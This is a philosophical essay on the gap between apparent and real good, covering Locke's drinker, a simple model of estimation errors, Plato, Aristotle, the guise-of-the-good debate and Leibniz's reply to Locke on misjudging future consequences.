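# Apparent Good and Real Good: Why Agents That Pursue What Looks Best Can Still Choose Badly

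## What is the difference between what looks good and what is good?

The apparent good is whatever seems good to an agent (a person, or anything else that chooses) at the time of choosing. The real good is what is in fact good for that agent, or for those the agent acts for, taking all the consequences into account. The two are usually the same. Philosophers since Plato have been interested in the cases where they differ, because an agent can act only on how its options look, and so can always aim at the good and still do badly.

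The English philosopher John Locke gives an everyday example in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). A man enjoys his wine, and a few hours later he has a sick stomach and an aching head. Locke thinks nobody would drink wine if the sickness came the moment he put down the glass. The man still drinks every day, only because the sickness comes a little later.

Locke gives no figures, but suppose the pleasure of the wine is worth +10 to the drinker, the sickness that is certain to follow is worth −16, and staying sober is worth 0. Drinking is then worth 10 − 16 = −6, so he does better to stay sober. The pleasure is a present consequence, which he has while he drinks, and the sickness is a remote consequence, which comes afterwards. Locke holds that nobody misjudges a present pleasure or pain taken by itself, since it is exactly as great as it feels. If acts had no later effects,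 people would always choose the best. They can choose badly because most acts do have later effects, which they have to estimate.

Locke measures good in pleasure and pain. Other theories would use a different measure, but the arithmetic that follows is the same for any of them.

### When an error changes the choice

Let V be the actual value of an option and V̂ (read "V-hat") its apparent value, the value the agent assigns to it when choosing. The error of estimate is e = V̂ − V. When e is positive, the option looks better than it is.

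Suppose that at the table the sickness looks like −6 instead of −16. Drinking then has an apparent value of 10 − 6 = +4 and an actual value of −6, an error of +10. Staying sober has an apparent and actual value of 0, so he drinks. If the sickness had looked like −12, he would still have overestimated the value of drinking by 4, but it would have looked like −2 and he would have stayed sober. Whether an error of estimate leads to a wrong choice therefore depends on how large it is.

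Take two options, a and b, where a is in fact the better: V(a) > V(b). An agent who goes by appearances picks b when V̂(b) > V̂(a). Each apparent value is the actual value plus an error, so this is the same as

V(b) + e(b) > V(a) + e(a),

and moving the terms around gives

e(b) − e(a) > V(a) − V(b).

The agent wrongly chooses b exactly when b's error exceeds a's error by more than the margin by which a is really better. If the two look equally good, the agent could choose either. For the drinker, the margin is 6. He drinks if the sickness looks smaller than 10, which is five-eighths of its true size.

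Errors in valuing options affect a choice only when they differ from one option to another. Someone who overrates every option by 20 will often be disappointed, but he will choose as well as a person with perfect foresight, because the errors cancel. Unequal errors can lead to a bad choice even when he doesn't overrate the worse option. A man who correctly values drinking at −6 will still drink if he wrongly values a sober evening at −8. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke* gives the example of a bitter medicine that looks like something to avoid until the patient learns what it does. A patient who refuses it has underrated the better option.

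The inequality also means that the loss from a wrong choice is always smaller than the difference in errors. An agent that wrongly chooses b loses V(a) − V(b), and it makes that mistake only when the difference in errors is larger than this loss. The drinker's errors differ by 10, for example, and he ends up 6 worse off. Close decisions are therefore easy to get wrong but do little harm, and a disastrous choice between two options requires a large difference in errors.

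### Judgement, evidence and luck

People often confuse how an option looks to the agent, how it should look on the evidence available to the agent, and how it turns out. The difference between the last two is hard to see in the drinker's case, because his sickness is certain and he has every reason to expect it. It is easier to see with a bet. A coin toss that pays 30 on heads and loses 10 on tails is worth +10 on average. Someone who takes the bet for that reason and loses has had bad luck but made no mistake.

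It helps to have a symbol for the third quantity. Let R be the value that the evidence supports. The error of estimate then splits into two parts:

e = (V̂ − R) + (R − V).

The first part is false judgement, the difference between how the option looked and how it should have looked. The second part is luck, together with anything the agent had no way of knowing. The two can cancel out. For example, wine makes a second drinker sick nine times in ten, so on the evidence drinking is worth 10 − 14.4 = −4.4 to him. He is convinced that it won't make him sick tonight, and it doesn't.

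| Case | How it looks (V̂) | What the evidence supports (R) | How it turns out (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locke's drinker | +4 | −6 | −6 |
| The good bet that loses | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| The second drinker, who escapes | +10 | −4.4 | +10 |

The second drinker judged badly even though his error of estimate is zero, so the inequality above needs careful reading. As written with V, it picks out choices that turned out worse than the alternative, regardless of who or what was to blame. Replacing V with R throughout limits it to choices that were already mistaken when the agent made them.

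Locke draws a similar distinction, though he does not discuss bets in these terms. He sets aside "invincible error", which he says hardly deserves the name of wrong judgement. Mistaking a poisoned bottle for a sound one when nobody could have told them apart would be an example. But he holds a man who chooses in haste answerable, even though the man chooses what he then judges to be good, because he could have stopped to examine it first.

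This leaves open how much evidence counts as available. At one point Locke says that whoever judges without informing himself to the utmost of his ability has judged amiss. Elsewhere he asks only for as much examination as the weight of the matter requires. The milder standard seems better, since inquiry takes time and effort, and choosing a glass of wine doesn't call for exhaustive research. Under that standard, R depends partly on how much was at stake.

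### Plato's tyrants

In Plato's *Gorgias* (466a–468e), written two thousand years before Locke, Socrates draws the same distinction in an argument about political power with Polus, a young follower of the orator Gorgias. Polus admires successful orators because, like tyrants, they can have anyone they please killed, stripped of his property or exiled. Socrates replies that orators and tyrants have the least power of anyone, because they do whatever they think best but almost nothing that they want, a claim Polus calls monstrous.

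Brown and Shaw show in *Socrates and Coherent Desire* that Polus accepts four claims that cannot all be true. He accepts that (1) power is the ability to do what one wants, (2) doing what one wants is the same as doing what one thinks best, (3) doing what one thinks best without intelligence is bad for the person who does it, and (4) power is good for whoever has it. The first two claims imply that power is the ability to do what one thinks best. By the third, that ability is harmful to people without intelligence, which contradicts the fourth. Socrates challenges the second claim.

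He begins with people who take medicine on a doctor's orders. They want health, not the unpleasant experience of taking the medicine. Merchants likewise want the wealth a voyage brings, not its danger and trouble. Acts such as walking and sailing are neither good nor bad in themselves, and people do them for the sake of good things. Killing or banishing someone is an act of the same kind. The tyrant banishes a man because he thinks it better for himself, so he wants the benefit. If the banishment in fact harms the tyrant, he has done what he thought best but failed to get what he wanted. In the notation above, the tyrant acts on V̂ but wants V.

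Many readers have suspected a trick here, because the early steps are about what the patient and the merchant take to be good, while the conclusion is about what is good in fact. *Gorgias 466a4–468e5* (Wolfsdorf, 2008) surveys the dispute. On one reading, people desire what they believe to be good, whether or not it is. Terry Penner defended a much bolder reading, on which people desire what is really good even when it differs from what they think it is. Wolfsdorf illustrates the difference with John, who wants to marry an heiress, which really would make him happy, and wrongly believes that Mary is one. On the first reading John wants to marry Mary, but on Penner's he does not, because marrying her will not bring him the happiness he is after.

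Penner's best support comes from the example of parents, who want what is best for their children. Only an unusually obtuse parent would think it very likely that this is the same as what the parent believes is best. Penner asks why people should not want the same for themselves. The example is persuasive about what people aim at, since a parent who learns that the chosen school is harming her child does not feel that she has got what she wanted. But it hardly shows that she never wanted the school. It is more natural to say that she wanted it because she was mistaken about what it would do. The distinction between apparent and real good needs only the modest half of Penner's view, that people care how things actually turn out and would give up a plan if they saw it was bad. Brown and Shaw end up with a stronger view, in which wanting is reflective desire and its object has to be good both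 in fact and in the agent's own judgment. Wolfsdorf is more sceptical, and thinks that Socrates borrows the premise that everyone desires the good from common opinion for convenience, without being committed to it.

The two papers also locate the tyrant's mistake differently. Wolfsdorf thinks the orators go wrong about means, because they lack the knowledge of causes that would tell them which acts bring about the goods they are after. Brown and Shaw think the problem goes further. Drawing on other dialogues, they take Socrates to hold that health and wealth are good only when used wisely, so the merchant can come home rich, as planned, and be no better off. Both kinds of mistake make V̂ differ from V, since an agent can be wrong about what an act will lead to, or right about that but wrong about what the result is worth.

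Earlier in the dialogue, Plato describes people who make a living by offering what seems good instead of what is good. Socrates says that cooks pose as doctors and claim to know which foods are best for the body, when they know only how to please. If a cook and a doctor had to compete over who understood food before a jury of boys, or of men as foolish as boys, the doctor would starve to death (464d–e). The jury would choose the apparent good because they can judge food only by its taste.

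### Aristotle on what we wish for

In *Nicomachean Ethics* (III.4), Aristotle takes up the question that divides readers of *Gorgias*. He is discussing wish, which is the desire for an end as opposed to the means to it. Some people say that we wish for the good, others that we wish for the apparent good, and Aristotle finds both answers awkward. If the object of wish is the good, then a man who chooses badly and pursues something bad does not really wish for it. If it is the apparent good, then nothing is by nature an object of wish. Each person wishes for what seems good to them, and different people can see even contrary things as good.

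Aristotle keeps both answers and says where each applies. The object of wish is, without qualification and in truth, the good, but for each person it is the apparent good. What appears good to a good person is truly good, while a bad person may wish for anything at all. Aristotle draws a comparison with bodies. Truly wholesome things are wholesome for a body in good condition, while other things are wholesome for a diseased one, and the same is true of what tastes bitter or sweet. The good person judges each kind of thing correctly and is, "as it were", the "norm and measure" of them.

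This could mean that things are good because the good person approves of them, which would leave no independent fact for him to be right about, or that he reliably recognises what is already good. The comparison with health supports the second reading, as does Aristotle's remark that the good person differs from others mostly by "seeing the truth in each class of things". On that reading, anyone who wants to know what is good would do well to consult him. But he is hard to identify in practice, because bad people find their own judgements as convincing as anyone else does, including their judgements about who is good.

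Aristotle adds that most errors seem to be due to pleasure, which appears to be a good when it is not. Moss (2009), in *Akrasia and Perceptual Illusion*, points to a fuller version in Aristotle's *De Anima* (III.10), where he says that what is pleasant now appears pleasant and good without qualification, "from a failure to look to the future". This nearly describes the man with the wine. It doesn't show that pleasure always deceives. Bonasio, arguing against Moss's view that for Aristotle pleasure is the apparent good, maintains that some pleasures both look good and are good, including a virtuous person's pleasure in acting well. The drinker's figures fit her point, because his +10 is real and he goes wrong only if he takes it for something close to the total.

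### Locke's puzzle

Locke thinks people can want different things without any of them being mistaken. A man who hunts and a man who studies may both be choosing rightly, because the same thing does not please everyone. Locke approves of a physician who told a patient with sore eyes that wine was good for him if he took more pleasure in its taste than in the use of his sight, and bad for him if not. Similarly, a drinker whose evening was worth +20 would still be 4 ahead after the sickness, so his choice would not be a mistake.

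But the man in Locke's example agrees the next morning that he would have done better to stay sober. He fails by his own standard, so a difference of taste can't explain the failure. Since people are always in earnest about their own happiness, Locke writes (II.xxi.58), the question remains "How men come often to prefer the worse to the better", and to choose what they admit has made them miserable. His main answer is that they misjudge what their acts will bring and what it will be worth. That can be the whole answer only if people always choose the option that looks best to them at the time, as the inequality above assumed. Someone who drinks while fully aware that he would do better to stop is at least an apparent counterexample.

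## Do agents always pursue what looks good to them?

The guise of the good is the claim that agents always pursue what looks good to them. The name comes from a scholastic formula, *quidquid appetitur, appetitur sub specie boni*, which means "whatever we desire, we desire under the guise of the good." Orsi's *The Guise of the Good* (2023) traces the idea through Western philosophy from Socrates onwards. According to Orsi's essay *The modern guise of the good*, the idea fell into relative obscurity after Kant, until Elizabeth Anscombe revived it in *Intention* (1957). Its defenders mean different things by it, and many defend a version too weak for Locke's puzzle.

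### Some good, or the best?

Suppose Locke's drinker sees exactly how bad drinking is and drinks anyway. He still sees some good in it, namely the pleasure, so he fits the weak version of the thesis, that people do only what looks good to them in some respect. But he is a counterexample to the strong version, that people always do what looks best to them overall.

According to Kirwin's draft paper *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, Plato's Socrates held the strong version, and most later defenders have held only the weak one. The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed a principle close to the strong version: if someone judges that x would be better than y, he wants x more than y. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, points out that this principle still allows a preference between equally good options, so someone who thinks a gift to Oxfam exactly as good as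 one to the American Heart Association can prefer to give to Oxfam.

Some versions of the thesis apply to desires, including desires that nobody acts on, while others apply only to intentions and intentional actions. Orsi (2015), in a survey also called *The Guise of the Good*, describes a further dispute about what it means for something to look good to an agent. Joseph Raz holds that the agent must believe there is something good about the action, while Tenenbaum holds that a desire is an appearance of the good, which the agent may or may not believe.

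Locke's puzzle depends on the strong version, applied to choices and understood as a matter of judgement. The inequality in the previous section assumed that the agent picks the option with the higher V̂, the value the agent assigns when choosing. The puzzle doesn't require every craving to involve some thought of the good, because a craving that the drinker resists doesn't change what he chooses. Locke himself did not keep to the strong version. According to Orsi's essay on the modern period, he first held that people always pursue the greatest apparent good, but later stressed that they can prefer less than the greatest good they acknowledge.

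None of these versions is restricted to moral goodness. A person who knows that a cutting remark is morally bad can still make it because he sees some other kind of good in it. The good also doesn't always have to be his own. Schueler, in a review of *Desire, Practical Reason, and the Good*, notes that on a common reading Aristotle's agents aim at what is good for them, while for Kant the rational will aims at what is good without qualification. A mother who ruins her health to look after a sick child may be doing what looks best to her overall, even though she can see that it is bad for her. Her V̂ and V have to include the child's good as well as her own, so she has made no error of estimate.

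### Arguments for the thesis

Plato argues for the thesis in the *Meno* (77b–78b). Meno, a young aristocrat from Thessaly, proposes that virtue is wanting fine things and being able to get them. Socrates doubts that wanting good things sets anyone apart, since everybody wants them. Meno disagrees. He thinks that some people want bad things, and that although some of these people mistake them for good things, others know that they are bad. Socrates says that people who make the mistake really want good things, and are wrong about which things those are. He then argues that nobody wants what they know to be bad:

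1. Whoever wants a thing wants to have it.
2. Someone who knows that a thing is bad knows that it will harm whoever has it, and so that it will harm him.
3. Harm makes people miserable, and to that extent unhappy.
4. Nobody wants to be miserable and unhappy.
5. So nobody wants what they know to be bad.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the fourth premise. The drinker doesn't want the headache, but he can want wine that he knows will cause it, because people often accept results they don't want in order to get something they do. Socrates could answer that he means nobody wants what they recognize as bad on balance. But this assumes that people's wants match their judgments of what is good or bad on balance, which is what he set out to show.

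Thomas Aquinas, in the *Summa Theologica* (I–II, question 8), argues from the nature of appetite in general. An appetite is an inclination, and he holds that everything inclines only towards what suits it, which is some good. In things without awareness, the inclination comes from their nature. In a person, it comes from how he apprehends the thing, so the will can tend towards something that isn't truly good if he apprehends it as good. This explains how someone can pursue the good and still choose badly. But the argument assumes that all things in nature tend towards their good, and a reader who doesn't share that assumption has little reason to accept the first step. Hobbes, who didn't share it, thought that the desire itself causes a person to act and that the goodness of what he desires plays no part.

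Anscombe's argument can do without this picture. She asks us to imagine a man who says that he wants a saucer of mud. He doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. We would try to find out what he thought was desirable about it, and if he told us that philosophers allow people to want anything at all, she thinks his answer would be "fair nonsense". Her followers have turned the example into an argument about what it takes to act for a reason:

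1. Someone who acts for a reason of his own can say why he is doing what he does.
2. His answer has to make the action intelligible to him, so he must see some point in it.
3. He sees a point in it only if there seems to him to be something good about it.
4. So whoever acts for a reason sees some good in what he does.

Most of the dispute is over the third premise. Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, tells the true story of Dave, who was walking home one night when he knelt in front of an oncoming car. It had seemed to him that this was what he should do. The car stopped just in time, and twenty-five years later he still couldn't explain why he had done it. Boswell concludes that it isn't enough for an action to strike someone as good or as the thing to do. The person has to see a particular kind of good in it, such as winning a game or saving a life.

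Boswell can therefore answer an objection from Kieran Setiya, one of the main critics of the thesis. Setiya argues that if a woman drinks coffee because she loves Sophocles, hearing that she considers this a good reason makes her action no less puzzling. Boswell agrees, but says that we would understand her aim if we learned that she thought drinking coffee honoured Sophocles, even if we found her idea of honour strange.

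Boswell has not quite proved the premise, since a critic can insist that the man with the mud merely has an odd desire. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only the weak version. The pleasure of wine gives drinking a point, and so makes sense of the drinker's action, whether or not he thinks that staying sober would be better.

### Urges and illusions

Gary Watson describes a squash player who has just lost and feels an urge to smash his racket into his opponent's face. The player doesn't think anything about doing this is good. If desiring something always included believing it is good, he could not have the urge.

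Tenenbaum replies that the urge is like an optical illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Similarly, hitting the opponent can look good to a player who knows it isn't. The reply also helps explain how people can want a cigarette even though they judge that smoking is bad in every way, including the pleasure it gives.

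This is convincing if the player only has the urge, but less so if he acts on it. Someone who has measured the lines still sees one as longer, but he wouldn't bet money on it. If he did, the illusion would explain why the line looked longer to him, but not why he bet against his own measurement. Kirwin similarly doubts that all defenders of the thesis would welcome as support a case in which someone acts on an appearance he fully recognises as an illusion.

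The reply raises a further problem for anyone who wants to explain bad choices as Locke does, by false judgement. If the squash player judges that hitting is worse but hits anyway, he acts against V̂ as the previous section defined it, which is how good he judges each option to be. A defender could redefine V̂ as how good each option appears to him. The player would then have chosen the option with the higher V̂, but false judgement couldn't explain his choice, because he judged correctly.

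Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, finds a different difficulty in a short passage by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man puts all the value of his life into celibacy but still wants sex. If everything he wants looks good to him, he must put some value into sex too, which contradicts the claim that he puts it all into celibacy. The appearance view seems to help, because sex could look good to him without his judging it good. Orsi thinks it doesn't, since the man would then be torn between two values rather than between one value and a desire that conflicts with it. Orsi grants that this isn't conclusive. I expect a defender would reply that putting value into something takes a judgement, and that something can look tempting without being judged good. But as with the squash player, the man's judgement would no longer determine what he finds good.

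### Wanting what is bad

In his *Confessions*, Augustine remembers stealing pears as a boy because it was forbidden. "I had no motive for my wickedness except wickedness itself," he writes. He seems to have wanted to steal because it was bad, but he is not satisfied with this explanation. He says that he would not have stolen the pears alone, and he wonders whether he was enjoying a sham freedom by doing what was not allowed. If so, he saw something good in the theft, in the company or the defiance.

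Anscombe treats Milton's Satan in the same way. She suggests that when Satan says "Evil be thou my good", the good of it for him is keeping his will free and unsubmissive. David Velleman, another critic of the thesis, complains that such a devil still loves the good and is "a rather sappy Satan". He thinks we can imagine a Satan who rejects every kind of good, including freedom and glory. Raz accepts that something like this is possible, but holds that such a Satan is drawn by the appeal of being contrary and isn't acting for reasons.

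The example of the devil is hard to assess because its author can stipulate the devil's psychology. Setiya gives a more ordinary example of someone who acts out of bitterness or self-hatred and gives as her reason that it will ruin things for her. Sometimes such a person thinks she deserves to suffer, so ruin looks just to her, and her case is consistent with the thesis that agents always pursue what looks good to them. But she may not think so, and insisting that she must would assume that the thesis is true.

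Michael Stocker's examples bear more directly on the strong version. He discusses depression and accidie, a listlessness that medieval Christians counted as a sin. A depressed person can judge that seeing her friends would be good yet feel no inclination to go. This is compatible with the claim that people pursue only what looks good, since she isn't pursuing anything. But if she judges that going would be better and deliberately stays at home, she hasn't done what looked best to her.

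Boswell suggests a reply when he discusses a miser who agrees that giving his employees a bonus would be charitable but is unmoved by the idea. Boswell distinguishes agreeing that something is good from really feeling or recognising its value. This distinction seems to apply to many depressed people, who can still say that the things they used to enjoy are good, even though those things no longer look good to them. But the reply defends the strong version only by separating how good something looks to a person from how good she would say it is. A depressed person's considered opinion may then be a poor guide to what she will do, and correcting her false opinions may not help her.

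### Acting for a reason one thinks is bad

Examples like these have led to a stalemate, because each side can redescribe the other's cases. Setiya therefore offers a general argument. Everyone agrees that people sometimes act for bad reasons. Suppose a man is running away because his house is on fire, but the fire does nothing to justify his running, because his family is trapped upstairs. These two facts are consistent, so Setiya sees nothing to stop the man from believing both. He could admit that he can't justify what he is doing at all, and still give the fire as his reason. He would then be acting for a reason while seeing no good in his action.

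Tenenbaum replies that two statements can be consistent even though nobody could believe both about himself. The standard example is Moore's paradox: "It is raining and I don't believe it is raining." Both halves could be true of someone, but it would be absurd for him to say so. In the same way, "I am running because of the fire, and the fire is no reason to run" might be true of a man who couldn't sincerely think it.

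The reply shows that Setiya can't simply infer what people can think about themselves from what is true of them. But it doesn't show that the man's thought is impossible, and the comparison with Moore's paradox is weaker than it looks. Hardly anyone says that it is raining and that he doesn't believe it, whereas people do say that they are doing something pointless while they carry on doing it. Setiya's example is a smoker who plans to quit at midnight and spends the evening finishing the packet because he won't be able to smoke tomorrow. He doesn't enjoy the cigarettes, and he knows that quitting tomorrow is no reason to smoke them.

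Like Tenenbaum, Kirwin rejects the inference, but she takes the smoker at his word. She holds that he acts intentionally, since he is in control and could stop, but only in a defective way. If we ask him why he goes on when he sees no point in it, he can only repeat that he won't be able to smoke tomorrow. He is reporting on himself as he might report on someone else, and he may be as baffled by his behaviour as we are. Kirwin concludes that the guise of the good is true of intentional action in its full or exemplary form, and that cases like the smoker's fall short of that form. In *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities*, Fix (2026) also argues that the supposed counterexamples are possible but not paradigm cases of acting.

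Kirwin's version of the thesis seems the best, because it doesn't have to claim that the smoker secretly sees some good in the last cigarette. It also explains why his behaviour strikes him as strange. But on this version, a particular choice need not have looked good to the person who made it. Someone who has chosen badly may have been deceived by how his options looked, as Locke supposed, or he may have seen them correctly and acted defectively. Kirwin counts weakness of will, or acting against one's better judgement, as defective in the same sense.

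### Making the thesis true by definition

Velleman and Peter Railton have pressed another objection, a dilemma about what defenders of the thesis mean by "good". If they mean something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, the thesis is false, because people plainly pursue other things too. If they mean whatever people aim at, the thesis is only trivially true.

Tenenbaum describes two attempts to find a meaning in between. Philip Clark thinks the idea of a good life can be general enough that everyone who deliberates is aiming at one, yet still mean more than "whatever deliberation aims at". Tenenbaum himself argues that a purely formal idea of the good can limit what counts as sound practical reasoning without specifying which things are good. He compares it with the role of truth in belief. To believe anything is to take it to be true, and this claim has content because beliefs can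 be false and people give them up when they find out. The comparison suggests that the thesis about the good has content if a person can pursue something as good and be wrong.

Thomas Hobbes writes in *Leviathan* (1651) that a man calls good "whatsoever is the object" of his appetite or desire. On the older view, a drinker wants wine because it looks good to him, but for Hobbes, at least as he is usually quoted, the drinker calls it good because he wants it. Calling the wine good then adds nothing to the explanation of why he wants it.

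Let D(x) be how strongly someone wants option x when he chooses. If "good" only means what he wants, then D(x) is both how good x looks to him and how good it is for him. V̂ then equals V for every option, so every error of estimate is 0. By the inequality in the previous section, he can choose wrongly only when the errors of the two options differ, and here they never do. Someone who always does what he most wants would therefore never choose wrongly, even if his choice made him sick the next day.

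Hobbes did not go quite so far. Elsewhere in *Leviathan* he says that whether an action's effect is good or bad depends on a long chain of consequences, which people can seldom see to the end, and that whoever foresees most deliberates best. So Hobbes can say that the drinker was wrong, because the drinker will hate the headache when it comes. But the drinker's good is then measured partly by what he will want tomorrow, not only by the desire he acted on, and he can be mistaken today about what he will want.

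The same thing happens if we define welfare by choice. Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices. Suppose we go further and say that x is better for someone than y just when he would choose x over y. Then whatever he chooses is better for him than what he turned down, and the drinker was right to drink because he chose to. Amartya Sen observes in *Rational Fools* (1977) that on such definitions a person can hardly avoid maximising his own utility unless his choices are inconsistent.

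The problem with the definition is clearest when someone doesn't know the facts. A man chooses a bottle labeled as wine over water, but the bottle contains poison. By the definition, the poison was better for him than the water. It's true that he chose what he took to be wine, not poison, but a choice described that way shows how the options looked to him, which is V̂, while his welfare depends on what was in the bottle.

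Economists can avoid the problem by treating people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, without using those choices to define it. If a man orders wine every evening, we have some reason to think he is better off with it, but we also have some reason to doubt this if he says every morning that he wishes he hadn't.

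## Which false judgements lead to a bad choice?

Locke thinks that a man who regrets his evening's drinking has misjudged it, and in II.xxi.60–70 of the *Essay* he classifies the ways people make such misjudgements. He begins with the one kind of judgement he thinks nobody gets wrong.

### Can a present feeling mislead?

Locke writes that for a present pleasure or pain taken by itself, the apparent good and the real good are "always the same", so nobody could wrongly choose an act that had no consequences. He argues that nobody would hesitate between the pains of honest work and the pains of cold and starvation if they faced both at once. Idle people choose badly because they would have to work now but won't go hungry until later.

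Plato had already argued for something close to the opposite. In his *Philebus* (Fowler's translation, 1925), Socrates tells Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, that some pleasures are false. Protarchus objects that an opinion can be false, but nobody would call the pleasure itself false. Socrates compares the soul to a book in which a scribe writes opinions and a painter illustrates them. One man's picture shows him with a heap of gold, enjoying himself immensely. If the gold never comes, Socrates says, both the picture and the man's pleasure in it are false. Locke could accept this example, because Socrates grants that whoever feels pleasure really feels it, and the man's mistake is about the future.

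Another of Socrates' arguments bears more directly on Locke's claim. Plato has Socrates say that pleasures and pains seem the wrong size when we compare them, as objects do when we see them from too near or too far away. A pleasure felt beside a pain seems greater than it is. Shaw, in *Plato on Pleasure and Pain*, likens this to a colour that looks brighter against a contrasting background. He imagines a hungry person who finds a meal exactly as pleasant as he expected. On Shaw's reading, the diner can still be wrong about how pleasant it is, because part of what he seems to enjoy comes from the contrast with his hunger. In the extreme case, someone whose pain has just stopped may think he feels pleasure when he is in a neutral state, which can no more be pleasant than something that is neither gold nor silver can be gold.

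Whether a pleasure can be smaller than it feels depends on what a pleasure is. Proios, in *A Story of Corruption*, takes Plato to mean that a person who feels bodily pleasure is perceiving a process in his body, and can misperceive its size before he makes any judgement about it. For Locke, the pleasure is just the feeling. Locke's view seems better suited to measuring how well someone's life is going, since a hungry diner gets all the enjoyment he feels, even if his hunger increased it. The contrast with his hunger can still mislead him into expecting the same enjoyment from the dish tomorrow on a full stomach, but Locke allows for mistakes about later pleasures.

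Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, raises a more serious difficulty, because his argument needs no special theory of pleasure. He thinks people are bad at judging their own current experience, even when they are calm and careful. In one example, his wife says he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again. He makes an honest effort to find the anger and can't, but he is wrong, because she reads his face better than he reads his own mind.

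A critic could say that the anger showed in his face but he didn't feel it. Schwitzgebel doubts that this explains every such mistake, and he has a better example from vision. Most people he asks believe they see a wide area of their desk clearly at any one moment. He then has them look straight ahead and attend to what lies away from the centre of their gaze, and most decide they were badly wrong about their experience. His evidence is informal, but if people can be that wrong about an experience they have all day, they can presumably be wrong about whether they are enjoying themselves.

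Schwitzgebel also distinguishes two meanings of "appears". The word can describe what an experience is like, as when one line in an illusion appears longer to someone who knows it isn't. Or it can express a judgement, as when it appears to someone that his party will lose the election. Locke says things in their present enjoyment "are what they seem". If he means that a pleasure feels the way it feels, he is right, but this doesn't show that anyone will choose well. To conclude that people would "infallibly prefer the best", he must also assume that they judge their feelings correctly, and sometimes they don't.

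This makes little difference to the drinker, because a splitting headache is hard to mistake for anything else. Schwitzgebel concedes that it is hard to be badly wrong about a really vivid pain. His doubtful cases are milder or less clear, such as a slight pain that someone confuses with an itch, or a football player who sincerely denies that he is hurt. A man who goes to the tavern every night because he believes he enjoys it, but is mostly bored there, is a harder case for Locke.

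Locke's claim has another problem. To compare two present pleasures by feeling alone, a person would have to feel both, but Locke says a few sections later that "We cannot well enjoy two pleasures at once". The person usually has to imagine at least one of them. The drinker can tell how much he is enjoying the wine, but he has to guess how much he would have enjoyed the evening without it.

### How consequences enter the account

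Locke says that people call things good or bad in two senses. In the proper sense, only pleasure is good and only pain is bad. People also call a thing good or bad because it will bring pleasure or pain later, and a creature with foresight can want or avoid it for that reason. The wine is bad in this second sense because it will cause the drinker pain later, even though his enjoyment of it is good in the proper sense. Almost all the mistakes on Locke's list concern these later effects.

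In the early 1700s, the German philosopher Leibniz wrote *New Essays on Human Understanding* (Bennett's edition, 2005), a point-by-point reply to Locke written as a dialogue. He likewise divides goods into the pleasing and the useful, and adds that a lesser good can become a real evil when someone gives up a greater good for it.

Locke uses no formulas, and the one below is an addition to what he wrote. Let g be the pleasure of drinking, s the size of the sickness, and p the probability that it follows. On the evidence, drinking is worth g − p × s. The drinker's figures are g = 10, s = 16 and p = 1, which gives −6. He can misjudge s or p, and he can also give the sickness less weight because it is in the future. If w is that weight, and hats mark his estimates, the apparent value of drinking is

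V̂ = g − w × p̂ × ŝ.

Locke thinks w should be 1, so that a pain tomorrow counts as much as the same pain now. Staying sober is worth 0, so the drinker drinks whenever w × p̂ × ŝ is less than 10. Any of the following mistakes is enough to cause a bad choice.

| What the drinker gets wrong | His sum | How drinking looks to him |
|---|---|---|
| He gives the sickness half its weight because it comes later | 10 − 0.5 × 16 | +2 |
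| He thinks the wine will do him less harm than it will | 10 − 9 | +1 |
| He thinks he may well escape the sickness | 10 − 0.6 × 16 | +0.4 |
| He leaves the sickness out | 10 − 0 | +10 |

### Distance, size and probability

Locke compares people who give too little weight to what is remote to spendthrift heirs, who give up a large inheritance for a little money now. He attributes this to the narrowness of our minds, which a present pleasure can fill. A drinker can make this mistake without being wrong about any fact. If asked how ill he will feel, he can correctly answer 16.

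A drinker who puts the sickness at 9 when it is really 16 is wrong about the facts. Locke describes him as judging that less evil depends on the act than really does. Perhaps he blames last week's sickness on the oysters. Leibniz doesn't think this mistake needs separate treatment from giving the sickness too little weight, because in both cases the person has a poor representation of the future evil. The man's order wouldn't show which mistake he had made, since giving the true sickness a weight of 9/16 also makes it count for 9. But the two mistakes call for different remedies. Evidence that the oysters were fine would help the man who blames them, but not the man who already expects to be ill and doesn't much care tonight.

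People can also admit how bad a consequence would be but think it may not happen. Locke says they expect to avoid it by "industry, address, change, repentance". The drinker may be counting on a glass of water before bed. If the probability of sickness really were only 0.6, drinking would be worth +0.4 and he would do well to drink, so his mistake is in his estimate of the probability, not in his willingness to take a risk.

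Locke says it is very irrational to risk a greater good for a lesser one "upon uncertain guesses". He probably means only to condemn careless guesses, since he adds that the fault lies in taking the risk before examining it properly. A ban on ever risking more than one stands to gain would be too strict. It would forbid crossing a street to buy a newspaper, which slightly risks one's life for a small pleasure.

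Leibniz says that the size of a possible evil and its likelihood are different kinds of quantity, so it makes no sense to ask which is greater. How much the evil should count depends on both, just as a rectangle's area depends on its length and breadth. For example, a sickness of size 16 with a probability of 0.6 counts as 9.6. Leibniz complains that nobody has yet worked out the branch of logic needed for estimating probabilities, and that most moralists who write about probability follow Aristotle in basing it on authority instead of likelihood.

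Because the estimates multiply, several slight mistakes can distort a choice as much as one large one. Suppose the drinker gives the sickness 15 percent too little weight, and also puts its size and its probability 15 percent too low. With only one of these mistakes, he would value drinking at −3.6 and stay sober. With all three, the sickness counts for only 16 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 9.8, so he values drinking at about 0.2 and drinks. He could check each estimate separately, find it roughly right, and still make the wrong choice.

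### Counting the future as nothing

Locke says that people sometimes reduce absent things "to perfect nothing" and conclude that no harm will follow. Leibniz points out that a person may do this by denying or doubting that the harm will come, or by picturing it so weakly and paying it so little attention that it plays no part in his choice. In either case, drinking looks worth +10 to him.

Locke needs a mistake of this kind to explain why believers sin. The remote good that most concerns him is heaven, and he holds that no pleasure or pain in this life bears any proportion to endless happiness or misery. Half of an endless misery is still endless, and a 0.6 chance of it is still worse than any pain in this life. Someone who underestimated how good or bad the afterlife would be, or who was unsure of it, would therefore still have overwhelming reason not to sin. Locke's sinner must either have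 left the afterlife out of account altogether or think he can be happy without heaven.

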